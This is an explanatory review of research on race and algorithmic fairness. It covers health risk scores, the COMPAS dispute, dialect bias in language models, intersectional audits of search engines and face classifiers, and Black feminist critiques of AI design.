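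The cause was unequal access to care, which meant that health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. The simple averages don't show this, because Black patients in the sample cost more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540 for white patients, but also had more chronic conditions, at 1.9 each compared with 1.2. Black patients went to the emergency department almost twice as often and had fewer outpatient visits.

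Statisticians call this problem label bias, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the health score as a well-known case. The label is the outcome that a program learns to predict, and here it understated one group's needs. A test that used the same label would have missed the problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), the program predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost reliably measures how much care people use.

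The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with the number of chronic conditions. On one measure, this reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* and by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The 2025 study tested AEquity, a tool that lets developers look for the problem earlier. The tool compared costs and illness as possible labels using a sample of only 1,024 patients.

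This case is evidence that technical corrections can be useful, since a better label would direct help to many sick people whom the old one missed. But the correction would not remove the cause of the problem, because Black patients would still have worse access to ordinary care.

### What the race column records

The COMPAS dispute also relied on race data that almost nobody examined. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of ProPublica's reporters how Broward County had decided each defendant's race, and he did not know. Police forces may ask people their race, copy it from another state record or judge it by appearance, and the race recorded for the same person can differ between records within one jurisdiction.

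Hanna, Denton, Andrew Smart and Jamila Smith-Loud, who all worked at Google, object more broadly that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, when it is a relation between people and institutions. Being a tenant is also a relation. It depends on a landlord, a contract and the law, so nobody could discover it by examining the tenant alone. Similarly, a person's race depends on who is classifying people and what follows from the classification.

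Hanna and colleagues draw much of their evidence from US history. A 1790 law restricted naturalisation to "free white" people, and applicants argued in court over who was white until Congress removed the racial bar in 1952. Census interviewers decided people's race until 1960, when the Census began asking people to identify their own. Hanna and colleagues also cite survey research which found that people who lose a job or go to prison may become more likely to place themselves in a darker racial category. If so, the criminal justice system can affect a person's recorded race as well as their record of re-arrest.

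They therefore divide race into several dimensions, adapting a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth:

| Dimension | How researchers usually record it | What it may help to study |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box that people tick on a form | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | An interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling |
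| Observed race, from interaction | An interviewer's judgement after hearing a person's accent, language or surname | Discrimination in work and housing |
| Reflected race | A question about what race others take the person to be | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair and facial features | Discrimination, unequal services |

Roth's scheme also included ancestry. Hanna and colleagues left it out because geneticists and sociologists have warned against treating genetic ancestry as race.

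Researchers who collect data should therefore explain where their categories came from and who assigned people to them, and should record more than one dimension of race if they can. Auditors should choose the dimension through which the system could discriminate. Software that analyses faces responds to skin, so auditors have tested it by skin type, which helped to reveal high error rates for Black women. A program that processes tenants' messages has no data on their skin but may respond to dialect. Hanna and colleagues also want auditors to ask first whether they need a racial breakdown. If a police force gathered its data through unlawful stops, auditors can identify that fault without comparing error rates.

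Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes suggested that software could find "race-like" groups in patterns of segregation, so that designers could address segregation without using the state's racial categories. Hanna and colleagues reject this proposal, arguing that people would still read the new groups as races and that groups based on housing segregation might make no sense in a criminal court.

Hanna and colleagues also criticize fairness measures themselves for treating groups as interchangeable. A gap in false positive rates is the same size whether the extra errors fall on Black or white defendants, though only errors against Black defendants would add to a long history of wrongful punishment. The formula does ignore this difference, but the people who use it can still treat one gap as more serious than the other. Hanna and colleagues do not show that a different record of race would have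 changed the findings about COMPAS. They have some reason to suspect that it might, because a survey study that compared five ways of recording race found that each gave a different picture of inequality. Testing this would require repeating the COMPAS analysis with better records.

### Can a test change only race?

Some computer scientists assess fairness for individuals instead of comparing group averages. They call a score counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different race. To test this, they draw a causal diagram with arrows from each fact about the person to the facts it influences. They then change the person's race in the diagram and work out what else would change.

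Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a program that grants visas. In their diagram, a person's country influences their religion, and country, religion and type of work all influence who gets a visa. A program that looked only at work would be counterfactually fair with respect to religion, because changing an applicant's religion would not change the result.

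Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that such diagrams misdescribe social categories. They discuss a diagram of university admissions in which arrows run from sex to career objectives and to choice of department. The diagram implies that sex is separate from both, so that a researcher could remove an arrow without changing what sex means. They compare this with religion. Being Catholic consists of certain beliefs, practices and doctrines rather than causing them, and without them there would be no Catholics to study.

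Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that race, like sex, cannot be separated from the social conditions that give it meaning. For example, a Black defendant from a heavily policed neighbourhood may have a score that depends on past arrests. If a researcher changes the defendant's race but keeps the neighbourhood, the school and the arrests, much of what race means in that city has stayed the same. If the researcher changes those too, the comparison is with someone who has lived a different life. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes their alternative, a "constitutive" model, which sets out the practices and beliefs that make up a category. People could then argue about whether a decision wrongs someone, given what the category means, though this is a moral question that a diagram cannot settle.

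Kusner and Loftus do not address this objection directly, but their article contains the main points of a defence. Researchers who build a causal model must state their assumptions about how inequality arises, so others can dispute them. The model can also show that a supposedly neutral fact, such as the number of previous offences, already reflects biased policing. Researchers can also run simple experiments, such as sending doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name and comparing the treatments they recommend. Kusner and Loftus admit that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments may underestimate discrimination. They also consider it a warning sign if ethnicity influences nearly every fact in the model, because an algorithm would then "paper over" a system that needs fundamental change.

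This last concession brings the two sides closer than they first appear. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that race in the United States nearly always fits that description. Their objection does not rule out experiments with names, provided that researchers describe them accurately. Such an experiment can show whether a signal of race changes a decision, without any theory of what race is, but not how the same person would have fared if they had been a different race from birth.

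### Colour-blindness in fairness research

Watson-Daniels asks why researchers concerned about racism so often end up working on something else, and draws the explanation from the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva. His book *Racism without Racists* identifies four frames of colour-blind racism, which are habits of argument that make racial inequality look reasonable.

1. **Abstract liberalism** applies ideals such as equal opportunity and individual choice without asking who has had the opportunities.
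2. **Naturalization** treats inequality as the way things are. People may say that neighbourhoods are segregated because everyone prefers to live among their own kind, and leave out the housing policies that kept Black families away.
3. **Cultural racism** blames inequality on the supposed failings of a group's culture, where earlier racists blamed biology.
4. **Minimization of racism** admits that discrimination exists but denies that it still makes much difference.

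All four could appear in the re-arrest example without anyone intending harm. A developer might defend a single cut-off for both groups as equal treatment, take the rates of 50% and 20% as natural facts about the groups, attribute the difference to culture, or assume that biased policing ended before the period the data cover.

Watson-Daniels connects abstract liberalism with the assumption that equality means equal performance across groups, whatever hierarchy already exists between them. Intersectionality is another example. Black feminists used the term for the combined effects of systems of oppression, but many fairness researchers reduced it to checking subgroups such as Black women, and then debated how many subgroups it was feasible to compute. Watson-Daniels also expects debate over whether a health care algorithm discriminates against Black patients to become debate over whether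 taking account of race is unfair to white patients. The vocabulary changes too, as papers that begin by discussing racism go on to discuss only "bias".

These examples are recognisable, but Watson-Daniels does not count how often they occur, so it is hard to say how much of the field they describe. Putting an argument into one of the frames also does not refute it, since a single cut-off may sometimes be the best policy and a police force may really have improved its data. The frames are more useful as a list of assumptions to check.

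### Dialect in language models

Bonilla-Silva's account suggests that a system could avoid negative statements about Black people and still treat them worse. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this with a method used to study human listeners. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They gave the models one version at a time, without mentioning race, and measured the probability the models assigned to different words describing the writer. They also ran the test with unmatched tweets on different subjects, which is less controlled but closer to ordinary use.

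Hofmann and colleagues found that the 12 model versions they tested, the newest of them GPT-4, tended to link African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". Overall, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that US psychologists had recorded since 1933. Yet when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. OpenAI had trained both models on people's ratings of their answers. A comparison with the older GPT-3 suggested that this training improved what models said about Black people but did not change the effect of dialect. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce a colour-blind racist ideology.

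Dialect also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a short text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. These figures do not predict real sentences, because no court decides cases this way. But the texts contained nothing relevant to guilt, so dialect is the most likely explanation for the difference. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

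All 12 versions are now old. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the broadest newer test, conducted between January and March 2026 on 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of matched texts. On average, they labelled the version in African American English professional in tone 77 percentage points less often than the other version, and its writer hireable 31 points less often. Both gaps ran in the same direction in all 19 models, and 16 also rated the writer as less intelligent.

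The finding about professional tone might simply reflect what employers count as professional, though that explanation works less well for intelligence. Törnberg also wrote the dialect into the texts systematically, which may have made it denser than in most people's writing. Hofmann and colleagues had found that denser dialect produces stronger stereotypes, so the direction of these results is more certain than their size.

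Törnberg ran a second experiment with names, and the hiring result was reversed. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names in otherwise identical texts, by about 3 percentage points on average. Yet 18 of the 19 rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the kind of bias that auditors most often look for. An auditor who changed only the names on job applications could conclude that these models favour Black applicants, and would miss the much larger penalty for dialect. This supports the advice of Hanna and colleagues to match the measure of race to the system.

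Measured bias also depends on how a model is questioned. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three older models to rate tweets for 12 traits. The gaps in ratings between dialects generally grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. Naming the dialect often made the bias worse. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but they had asked about African Americans as a group, not about a labelled text. Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from one small model by training it to give both versions the same ratings. When the model rated tweets separately, this narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others.

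Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on judgements about housing. When the models considered the writer as a possible roommate, all ten linked African American English more strongly with negative words. However, the effects were small, and only modestly larger than the effects of trivial changes, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Both "dirty" and "clean" became more likely for African American English, even though they are opposites, which suggests that part of the effect comes from the models' unfamiliarity with the dialect. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), the adjectives that three small models chose and the backgrounds they inferred differed clearly by dialect. Their answers hardly differed by dialect when they had to choose between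 two jobs or say whether someone was likely to cause trouble.

Models released after GPT-4 therefore still show dialect bias, though its size varies greatly with the task. GPT-5, one of the newest models in these studies, is more than a year old, and its successors may behave differently.

### The case for measuring

Most of the criticisms in this section depend on a comparison between groups. ProPublica based its case against COMPAS on a difference in error rates. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the health score by counting the illnesses of Black and white patients who had the same score. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues counted the white members of the CHI Academy, and Benjamin's argument about Beauty AI begins with the number of dark-skinned winners. Without such comparisons, it would be hard to show that colour-blind rules produce unequal results, which is the claim that critical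 race theorists most need to establish.

Measures also let people dispute claims about bias. Northpointe could reanalyse ProPublica's data, and the argument led researchers to work out why the two sides' measures conflict. Watson-Daniels suggests that a biased output could be a useful sign that racism persists in the setting that produced the data, since colour-blind racism is otherwise hard to see. Hanna and colleagues also accept that researchers need to measure race. They distinguish between using a comparison to describe what a system does and treating equality on one measure as the goal, and they object mainly to the second.

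This defence assumes that outsiders can get the data. Obermeyer and colleagues had access to a system's inputs, predictions and results, but they note that such access is rare and that companies usually keep large-scale algorithms to themselves. If a company publishes only the fairness measure its product passes, critics have little to contest.

A system can also achieve equality by treating more people badly. In the re-arrest example, false positive rates would be equal if the score wrongly flagged 180 more people in group B, but this would help nobody in group A. Hanna and colleagues cite the technology researcher J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who wants people to reject the idea of putting human beings in cages. Comparing groups cannot show whether she is right, because a jail that held both groups at the same rate would pass the test for fairness.

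## What does Black feminist thought reveal about search engines, face analysis and design?

Comparing groups can hide harm when the groups are too broad. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, found that US courts made this mistake with Black women. Her idea of intersectionality led computer scientists to test software on smaller groups, which has exposed serious faults. Black feminists usually want more than such tests, because accuracy tests cannot settle who should control the software or what it is for.

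### Five women against General Motors

In the 1970s, five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system, which decided who was laid off. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all the Black women it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The women argued that the system prolonged the effects of the earlier discrimination.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal court considered the plaintiffs' sex and race claims separately. It found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to prolong, because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against General Motors. They replied that this would defeat the purpose of their suit, which concerned the treatment of Black women. The court refused to let them combine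 the two claims because it feared creating new protected groups governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

If a factory hires 100 white women, 100 Black men and no Black women, its managers can point to the white women when someone alleges sex discrimination and to the Black men when someone alleges race discrimination. Only a count of Black women reveals the exclusion. Crenshaw adds that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" also combine race and sex, since they do not claim that the employer mistreats white women or Black men. She found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for combining the two.

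An appeals court upheld the General Motors ruling in 1977 but did not fully accept its reasoning, and another held in 1980 that the law does protect Black women. Combined claims have still fared badly. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) cites a sample of rulings made without a trial, in which employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims, compared with 73% of employment discrimination cases in general. The gap is only suggestive, because the sample does not isolate Black women and people with weak cases may add extra claims.

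*Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983) shows how the problem affects statistical evidence. Moore, a Black woman, alleged race and sex discrimination in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women held at most 2.2% of the company's first-level supervisory posts and none of the jobs in its top five labour grades. Because Moore had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the court did not let her represent all women, so she could not use the figures for women as a whole. The court then counted only Black women whom it considered qualified. Promoting two would have given Black women their expected share of supervisory posts, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a gap. Under this approach, the fewer Black women a company employs, the harder it is to prove statistically that it discriminates against them.

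Crenshaw concluded that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". An employer may treat Black women as it treats white women, as it treats Black men, or as it treats nobody else. Nobody can tell which by studying only white women and Black men.

### Standpoint and the matrix of domination

Crenshaw wrote about the harms that a court can recognise, and Patricia Hill Collins, in *Black Feminist Thought*, writes about who is well placed to notice them. One of her examples is the Black domestic worker, who cleaned white families' homes and raised their children. She saw how these families lived and how they justified their position but never belonged to them, which made her what Collins calls an "outsider within". Black women compared these experiences and built up shared knowledge, which universities seldom recognised because Black women did not run them.

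This is a standpoint argument, meaning that people's position in society affects what they can easily learn about it. Collins thinks every group's view is partial. She does not think the most oppressed group sees most clearly, or that all Black women hold the same views. The argument therefore gives designers a reason to consult Black women, but not to assume that any one of them speaks for the rest.

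Collins later divided the matrix of domination into four domains of power. The structural domain consists of the laws and large institutions that distribute jobs, housing and money. In the disciplinary domain, officials and managers apply rules and watch people. The interpersonal domain is how people treat each other day to day, and the hegemonic domain contains the ideas that make inequality look natural. These ideas include what Collins calls controlling images. Bosley, Blunt and colleagues describe these in *Bringing Black Feminist’s Thoughts, Self-Definitions, and Creative Agency to Digital Media* as stereotypes that people use to justify oppression. They include the "mammy", the "welfare queen" and the "jezebel", a Black woman who supposedly always wants sex. White Americans used the jezebel stereotype to excuse the rape of enslaved women.

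### Searching for "black girls"

The information scholar Safiya Umoja Noble, who had worked in advertising, found the jezebel stereotype again on Google. In 2009 a colleague suggested that she search for "black girls", and the results stunned her. She later got similar results while looking for something to entertain her preteen stepdaughter and the girl's cousins.

In *Google Search*, Noble (2013) analysed the first page of results for "black girls" as it appeared on 18 September 2011. She used critical discourse analysis, which involves describing a text, interpreting how people produce and read it, and explaining it in terms of its social context. She read the headings, descriptions and advertisements, and followed links to compare the sites with their descriptions. Five of the first ten results sexualised Black girls. Three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and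 girls, and one was for a British band of white men called Black Girls. All of the advertisements were sexual, although some were presented as dating services.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, counts Noble's audit among the earliest and most important audits of search. It was small, covering one phrase on one day, and Noble acknowledged that results varied with location and filters. But for years she had also asked her students to try the search, and they kept finding pornography. They found much less of it when they searched for "white girls".

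In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) objects that explaining search results by what users want excuses the company that designs the ranking. A 2013 United Nations campaign explained them this way when it printed Google's suggested endings for phrases such as "women should" over the mouths of women, as evidence of the public's sexism. Noble's best argument applies even if popularity explains the results. People looking for pornography would outnumber Black girls even if every Black girl searched for herself, so ranking by popularity lets other people decide how a minority appears. In Noble's example, pornography appeared even though the people searching had not asked for it.

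Noble also blames advertising, which earns Google most of its money. She argues that commercial interests help to push some sites up the page. Her evidence for this is weaker, because she could not inspect the ranking algorithm, and explicit advertisements beside the results do not show that money affected the results themselves. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, gave The Markup (2020) a different explanation. She said that pornography companies had been better at making pages that Google could associate with the phrase, and that too few people were publishing other material for young Black women. Noble replied that there were many Black communities online and that search engines did not reflect them.

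### What Google changed

Noble (2012) thanked Google in a note dated 15 April 2012 for changing its algorithm so that pornography no longer dominated the results, though her book dates the change to August. But by the end of that year, a site called "Black girls are easy" had risen to the top. By 2020, The Markup found that the search led to organisations such as Black Girls Code, which teaches programming.

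The Markup then tested Keyword Planner, the tool that suggests search terms to Google's advertisers. For "Black girls" it returned 435 suggestions, of which Google's own filter marked 203 as adult. Many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and the equivalent phrases for boys also returned mostly pornographic suggestions, but "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions at all. Google said that its filter had failed, and appears to have blocked all such combinations soon after The Markup contacted it. It did not explain the empty results for white children. The old association between Black girls and pornography had persisted for eight years in advertising, the part of Google's business that Noble singles out, although this still does not show that advertising affects the search ranking.

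Urman and Makhortykh (2022) came closer to testing that claim with a larger audit, *Foreign beauties want to meet you*. They combined 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with seven words such as "women" and "boys", and ran the resulting 1,694 searches from servers in Washington and Dublin on nine days in July and August 2020. The sexualised results for "Black girls" had gone, but searches about women from eastern Europe, Asia and Latin America still often led to "mail-order bride" sites. More than 80% of the advertisements appeared on searches about women, and more than 90% promoted dating or bride sites.

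The popularity of a search explained little about whether advertisers bought space on it. In the US data, six of the ten searches with the most advertisements were less popular than the typical search without any. There was only slight evidence that advertisers influenced the unpaid results. Their sites made up 2.9% of unpaid links on US searches with many advertisements and 2.3% on the rest, while the Irish data showed no significant difference.

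Urman and Makhortykh take the repaired search as proof that Google can remove such results when it chooses. The repair also suggests that the company fixes the searches people complain about. Meanwhile, engineers elsewhere were collecting the same material to train new systems. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) describes a search tool for LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The query "Black-woman" returned pictures from pornographic sites, as did "Latina" and even "Aunty".

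### Gender Shades

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 sources and distinguished several kinds of harm. Noble studied representational harm, in which a system portrays a group in a demeaning way. A system can also cause quality-of-service harm by working less well for some people. Joy Buolamwini, then a researcher at MIT, experienced this when she tested commercial face analysis on herself. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page, some companies' products did not detect her face and others labelled it male.

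In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' gender classifiers, which guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The usual test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They rated each person's skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, then grouped the ratings as "lighter" or "darker". According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), earlier researchers had used geography as a stand-in for race, but none had tested by skin type, either alone or combined with gender. The chapter adds that both women credit their own lives and their reading on intersectionality for the idea.

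In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the same companies about a year later. The table gives the share of each group that the classifiers got wrong.

| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
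| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

An error rate of a third is very poor, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time. IBM's error rate was 12.1% overall, 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people. All three averages understate the problem for darker-skinned women. Face++ is even closer to the General Motors case. It made slightly fewer mistakes with darker men than with lighter men, so a test that used only men would have found no bias against darker-skinned people.

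The figures also fit Crenshaw's claim that the combined effect of racism and sexism is greater than their sum. IBM's classifier had an error rate 6.8 percentage points higher for lighter women than for lighter men, and 11.7 points higher for darker men than for lighter men. If the two disadvantages only added up, the error rate for darker women would have been 18.8%, but it was almost twice that.

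The second audit shows that publicity can get companies to act. *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms* reports that IBM and Microsoft had promised to test their products and diversify their training data. But Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon, which the first audit had left out, and found an error rate of about 31% for darker-skinned women and no errors for lighter-skinned men. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a similar pattern at Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited for this task either and which had notably larger gaps than its competitors. Companies seem to fix the problems that outsiders have measured, as Google did with its search results for "black girls".

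Nobody can update the whole table, because IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender classification. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, reports that researchers have since found similar gaps in face recognition, age estimation and emotion recognition. Face recognition software matches a face to a particular person rather than classifying its gender, but here too averages can mislead. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a face-search system that British police use, and officials published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

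Gender Shades tested the products on official portraits, which are clearer than most photographs. It grouped people by skin type, which is not the same as race, and used only two genders, as the products did. These limits do not explain error-rate gaps of more than 20 percentage points between groups in the same set of portraits.

### How many groups are enough?

Buolamwini and Gebru compared four groups. If they had kept all six skin types separate, they would have had 12 groups. Five racial categories, three genders, four age bands, three sexual orientations and a yes-or-no question about disability would make 360 groups (5 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2). Divided equally among those groups, their 1,270 portraits would provide only three or four faces for each.

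Small groups make error rates unreliable. About 270 of the portraits showed darker women, so IBM's 34.7% error rate for them has a margin of error of nearly six points either way. In a group of four, a single mistake changes the rate by 25 points. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three points, a tester needs about 384 people in the group, or about 138,000 for all 360 groups. Moore faced the same problem in court, and the judges in *DeGraffenreid* had already worried about how many protected groups could be created by combining categories.

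Testing only a few groups can miss discrimination against smaller groups within them. Suppose a lender approves every Black man and every white woman who applies, and rejects every white man and every Black woman. If the four groups are the same size, the lender approves half of Black applicants, half of white applicants, half of men and half of women. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, because the decisions look fair only for the groups that someone chose to check.

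The philosopher Youjin Kong argues that dividing people into finer groups does not solve the problem. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), Kong examines the usual definition, which calls an algorithm intersectionally fair if the probability of an outcome is about the same for every combination of protected attributes. Researchers who use this definition must either keep splitting groups indefinitely or stop at an arbitrary point and risk gerrymandering. Kong's deeper objection is that the definition treats race and gender as attributes in a dataset and leaves out racism and sexism, which are relations of power. A lender that rejected applicants from every group at the same rate would satisfy it. Kong calls an algorithm fair in a strong sense only if it helps to challenge oppression.

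Computer scientists have a good answer to the point about endless splitting, which is that they do not need to list the groups in advance. Kearns and colleagues proposed a program that searches a very large family of overlapping groups for the one that a model treats worst, so that developers can correct the model and search again. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) applies a related method to gender classification. The researchers trained a classifier that was 98.4% accurate on pictures of celebrities but misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men in another collection. Their method finds patterns in the faces that predict the classifier's mistakes, corrects for them and repeats the search, without access to the classifier's internal workings. One test used 855 of the Gender Shades portraits to find mistakes and 415 to check the result.

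Such a search can find a group that nobody thought to name. But it needs enough examples to distinguish a pattern from chance, and Kearns and colleagues deliberately gave less weight to smaller groups, so very small minorities remain poorly protected. The method also does not answer Kong's deeper objection, since equal error rates cannot show whether a lender's terms exploit everyone who accepts them. Strong fairness, however, is much harder to test than equal error rates, because people disagree about what would challenge oppression.

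### Black women and language models

Tests of language models show that the worst-treated group is not always the one people expect. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that signalled race and gender. The models gave higher scores to Black and white women than to men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men the lowest scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

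An average for all Black applicants would have hidden this, because the higher scores of Black women would have offset the lower scores of Black men. The experiment therefore supports Crenshaw's method but not the assumption that disadvantages always accumulate for Black women. It tested only names, so for a Black woman who writes in African American English, the dialect penalty that Törnberg measured might far outweigh the advantage of her name. All five models in the résumé experiment are now old, and their successors may score people differently.

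A model can also stereotype Black women while praising them. In *Marked Personas*, Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary people of different races and genders, and looked for the words that set each group apart. For Black women, these included "strong" and "resilient". One such description might be welcome, and a filter for insults would not catch the pattern, but it resembles a controlling image in which Black women can endure anything and so need no help.

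### Authorship and power in HCI

Yolanda Rankin and Jakita Thomas made a similar complaint about HCI three years before Kong. In *Straighten Up and Fly Right* (2019), they argued that researchers had adopted the word intersectionality but left out the Black women who developed it and the analysis of power that gave it a purpose. A researcher might record each participant's race, gender and age and call the study intersectional without considering who profits from the product. Even Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues, who write about racism, define intersectionality in terms of overlapping identities, which is milder than Crenshaw's account of courts that deny people a remedy.

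Authorship affects what people learn as well as who gets credit. Someone who meets intersectionality in a paper on fairness measures may learn only the subgroup test, whereas someone who reads Crenshaw will also learn why courts rejected the evidence. But an idea can be useful to people who do not share its authors' aims. Gender Shades improved three companies' products, although it contains little explicit theory of power. Rankin and Thomas's criticism is strongest where the missing analysis would have changed a study's conclusion, and finding out how often that happens would take a systematic review.

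Bosley and colleagues, most of them Black women, criticize *Clouds Over Sidra*, a virtual reality film made with the United Nations and Samsung. The film places viewers in a refugee camp and is narrated by Sidra, a 12-year-old Syrian girl. Its makers hoped to create empathy by putting people in her position. Bosley and colleagues object that viewers do not see Sidra until the end, so her body serves mainly as a vehicle for their experience. They draw on Black feminist film criticism, which examines who is looking and who is visible. They identify a choice that designers could easily overlook, though only a study of viewers could show whether it makes people think less about Sidra as a person.

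They also describe a project in which Rankin and a co-author worked with Black women who play video games. The players wanted characters with more realistic and varied bodies, authentic cultural experiences and more control over how they appeared. They were describing what a good game would contain rather than reporting errors, so an accuracy test would not have produced these requests.

### Should Black women want better face analysis?

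Lelia Marie Hampton doubts that better performance is the right goal for algorithms. *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression* (2021) describes a double bind in which Black people are both invisible and too visible. A face classifier may fail to recognise a Black woman, while the police may use similar software to pick her out of a crowd. Improving the software would reduce recognition failures but could worsen police surveillance. Hampton also disputes that a more diverse workforce will end algorithmic harm, since new employees may have no power over what a company sells. She calls for abolishing oppressive systems and for developing algorithms with the consent and involvement of the communities they affect.

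In *Are we in a Burning House?*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Oduro tries to turn these concerns into a policy test. Oduro borrows the "Black Women Best" principle from the economist Janelle Jones, who argued that policymakers should judge economic policy by whether Black women prosper under it. Oduro asked four Black women in a group conversation, and a fifth by email, what AI would look like if its purpose were to uplift Black women. One of them, Chibundo Anwuli Egwuatu, wondered whether AI was "a burning house" that nobody should want to enter.

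Oduro concluded that the needs of Black women should come first and that AI matters only where it serves them. This would require technology companies to end government contracts for surveilling Black people, invest in Black women's research and act on it. Oduro cited Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote Gender Shades, as evidence that hiring Black women researchers is not enough, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

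The principle does not require collecting more data about Black women. Slave traders and plantation owners kept detailed records to profit from the people they enslaved, and Oduro fears that collecting more images of faces would extend this history of surveillance. She would rather ban or limit face recognition than make it more accurate. Her position is reasonable for a system used mainly to watch people, but it is less convincing for a medical tool that misses disease in darker skin, because patients have much to gain from better data.

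Five people cannot represent Black women in general, and Oduro offers the essay only as a starting point for consulting them. The larger problem is that the essay assumes, as the Combahee River Collective did, that policies that work for Black women will work for everyone else. In the résumé experiment, a developer who checked only how the models treated Black women would have seen good results and missed the penalty for Black men.

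## How does the surveillance of enslaved people bear on facial recognition?

Simone Browne, a scholar of Black studies, examines the history behind Oduro's comparison between collections of faces and the records of slave traders. Her book *Dark Matters* (2015) starts with slavery. She argues that slaveholders and colonial officials had their own methods of identifying, recording and tracking Black people, and that historians of surveillance had mostly left these methods out. Briarpatch's review of the book, also titled *Dark Matters*, notes that most accounts instead present modern surveillance as a product of the fear that followed 11 September 2001.

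### Brands, a ledger and lanterns

Slave traders and planters burned letters or symbols into people's skin. A buyer, or a stranger who caught a runaway, could see from the brand who claimed to own the person. Owners also described brands in the newspaper notices they placed when people escaped. Browne treats branding as an early form of biometric identification, which means using the body to establish who someone is.

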